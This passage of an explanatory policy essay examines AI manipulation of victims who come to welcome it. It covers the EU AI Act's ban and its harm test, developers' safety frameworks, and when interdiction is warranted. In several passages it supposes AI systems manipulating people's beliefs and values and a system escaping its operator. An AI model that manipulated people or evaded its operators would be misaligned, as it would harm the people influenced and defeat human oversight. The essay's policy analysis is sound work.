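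The answer probably depends on the attacker. Other capable systems are likely to be available to help defend against a fraudster, a political campaign or one company's product, and Buterin's proposals seem worth building now. Kokotajlo has the better argument if the attacker is a single system far ahead of the rest, because the defenders would depend on tools they couldn't check.

### What European law prohibits

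Governments can also act against manipulation before it succeeds. Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative systems, and according to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator, the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission divides it into four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
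2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The techniques aim to distort people's behaviour materially, or have that effect. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision that people would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to those people or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

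The ban can apply even if nobody intended the manipulation, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also notes. For example, it can cover a chatbot that learned manipulative techniques from its training data without its developer intending it. A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

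National authorities can act on their own initiative, and anyone with grounds to suspect a violation may complain. The pensioner's daughter could therefore report the chatbot that her mother adores, even if her mother doesn't recognize the manipulation or want it to stop. The authority would still have to prove all four conditions.

### Whether contented victims meet the harm test

The harm condition is the hardest to prove when victims are content. The Commission's guidelines, which are not binding, list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm as the main kinds. They mention wider harm to society as something that may add to these. Impaired autonomy belongs to the third condition, so it doesn't seem to count as significant harm by itself. Courts may read the article differently, but the guidelines suggest these results:

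| Contented victims | Possible harm | Harm condition |
|---|---|---|
| A pensioner who gives her savings to a fraudulent chatbot | Financial | Probably met |
| A town that an AI campaign persuades to give up its grid | Physical, to hospital patients | Probably met |
| A man who happily depends on an AI companion | Psychological, if evidence shows damage to his mental health | Depends on the evidence |
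| The woman who left her career for the farm and is flourishing | None of the main kinds | Probably not met |

The victim's contentment is therefore no defence if someone can measure the loss. The guidelines also count long-lasting or irreversible harm as more serious, which would help when the victim refuses to undo it. But an authority must first show that there is a harm. The ban probably wouldn't cover an attack that changed only what people value and left them healthy and solvent. The Commission adds that authorities should read the prohibitions narrowly because the fines are so high.

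The ban also works only on those who fear a fine. It gives companies a reason to test their products, but it won't deter a hostile state or a system that has escaped its operator.

### Manipulation in developers' safety frameworks

Some AI companies publish frameworks that set the levels of capability at which they will take extra precautions. In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a level for harmful manipulation to its framework. A model reaches that level if someone could misuse the model to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes settings, with severe harm as a likely result. In the first version of its own framework, from December 2023, OpenAI tracked persuasion as a category of serious risk. In April 2025 it dropped the category and left the problem to other rules, such as a ban on using its products for political campaigning.

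The European Union's July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI narrows this difference. It names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess in their most capable models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed the code, and Meta refused.

A test before release doesn't depend on a complaint, so it can protect contented victims, who are unlikely to make one. But it can only find the effects it measures, and a trial of a single conversation would miss those that develop over months of use. DeepMind's threshold also refers to beliefs, behaviour and severe harm, so somebody still has to decide whether a contented population has been severely harmed. A threshold for value-altering harm should include how long a change in values lasts and whether people abandon their new values after learning how they acquired them.

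### Which attacks call for interdiction

The earlier illustration gives a rough idea of how much more interdiction is worth when manipulation removes the wish to recover. If an attack has probability p, would cause a loss L, and leaves a chance r of full recovery, then stopping it saves an expected

p × L × (1 − r).

In that illustration, the chance of recovery, r, was 0.68 for an ordinary harm and 0.036 for one that removes the victim's motive to recover. Stopping the attack therefore prevents 32% of the expected loss in the first case and 96% in the second, three times as much. If outside defenders could raise the chance of recovery in the second case to 0.5, the ratio would fall to about 1.6. With these invented numbers, the argument supports spending considerably more on stopping attacks, but not abandoning other defenses.

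For many attacks, the defences above should leave someone able to respond. Fraud leaves bank records, some people don't use a given companion app, and foreigners can observe a campaign aimed at one country. Where the effects also fade once the influence stops, governments can reasonably let a system operate while watching it closely, provided they keep the power to switch it off.

Blocking a system deserves priority over repairing its damage later when the system could reach nearly everyone, including officials and the AI systems that advise them, and no trustworthy analyser could keep up with it. The case is strongest if the changes would also persist after the system stopped, because a pause would neither reveal the damage nor undo it. Experiments so far don't show that any AI system can do all this, but a government that waited for proof from a whole population might find nobody still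 willing to act on it. The evidence for blocking a system therefore has to come from tests before release and from limited trials.

Interdiction can mean restricting a system instead of refusing to build it. A regulator could limit how long an AI companion remembers its users, or forbid any one model from advising every ministry. It could also require companies to release highly persuasive systems in stages, starting with a small group of users who can leave at any time. That would leave unexposed people to compare the group with, and the company could still withdraw the system before millions of users had become attached enough to campaign to keep it.
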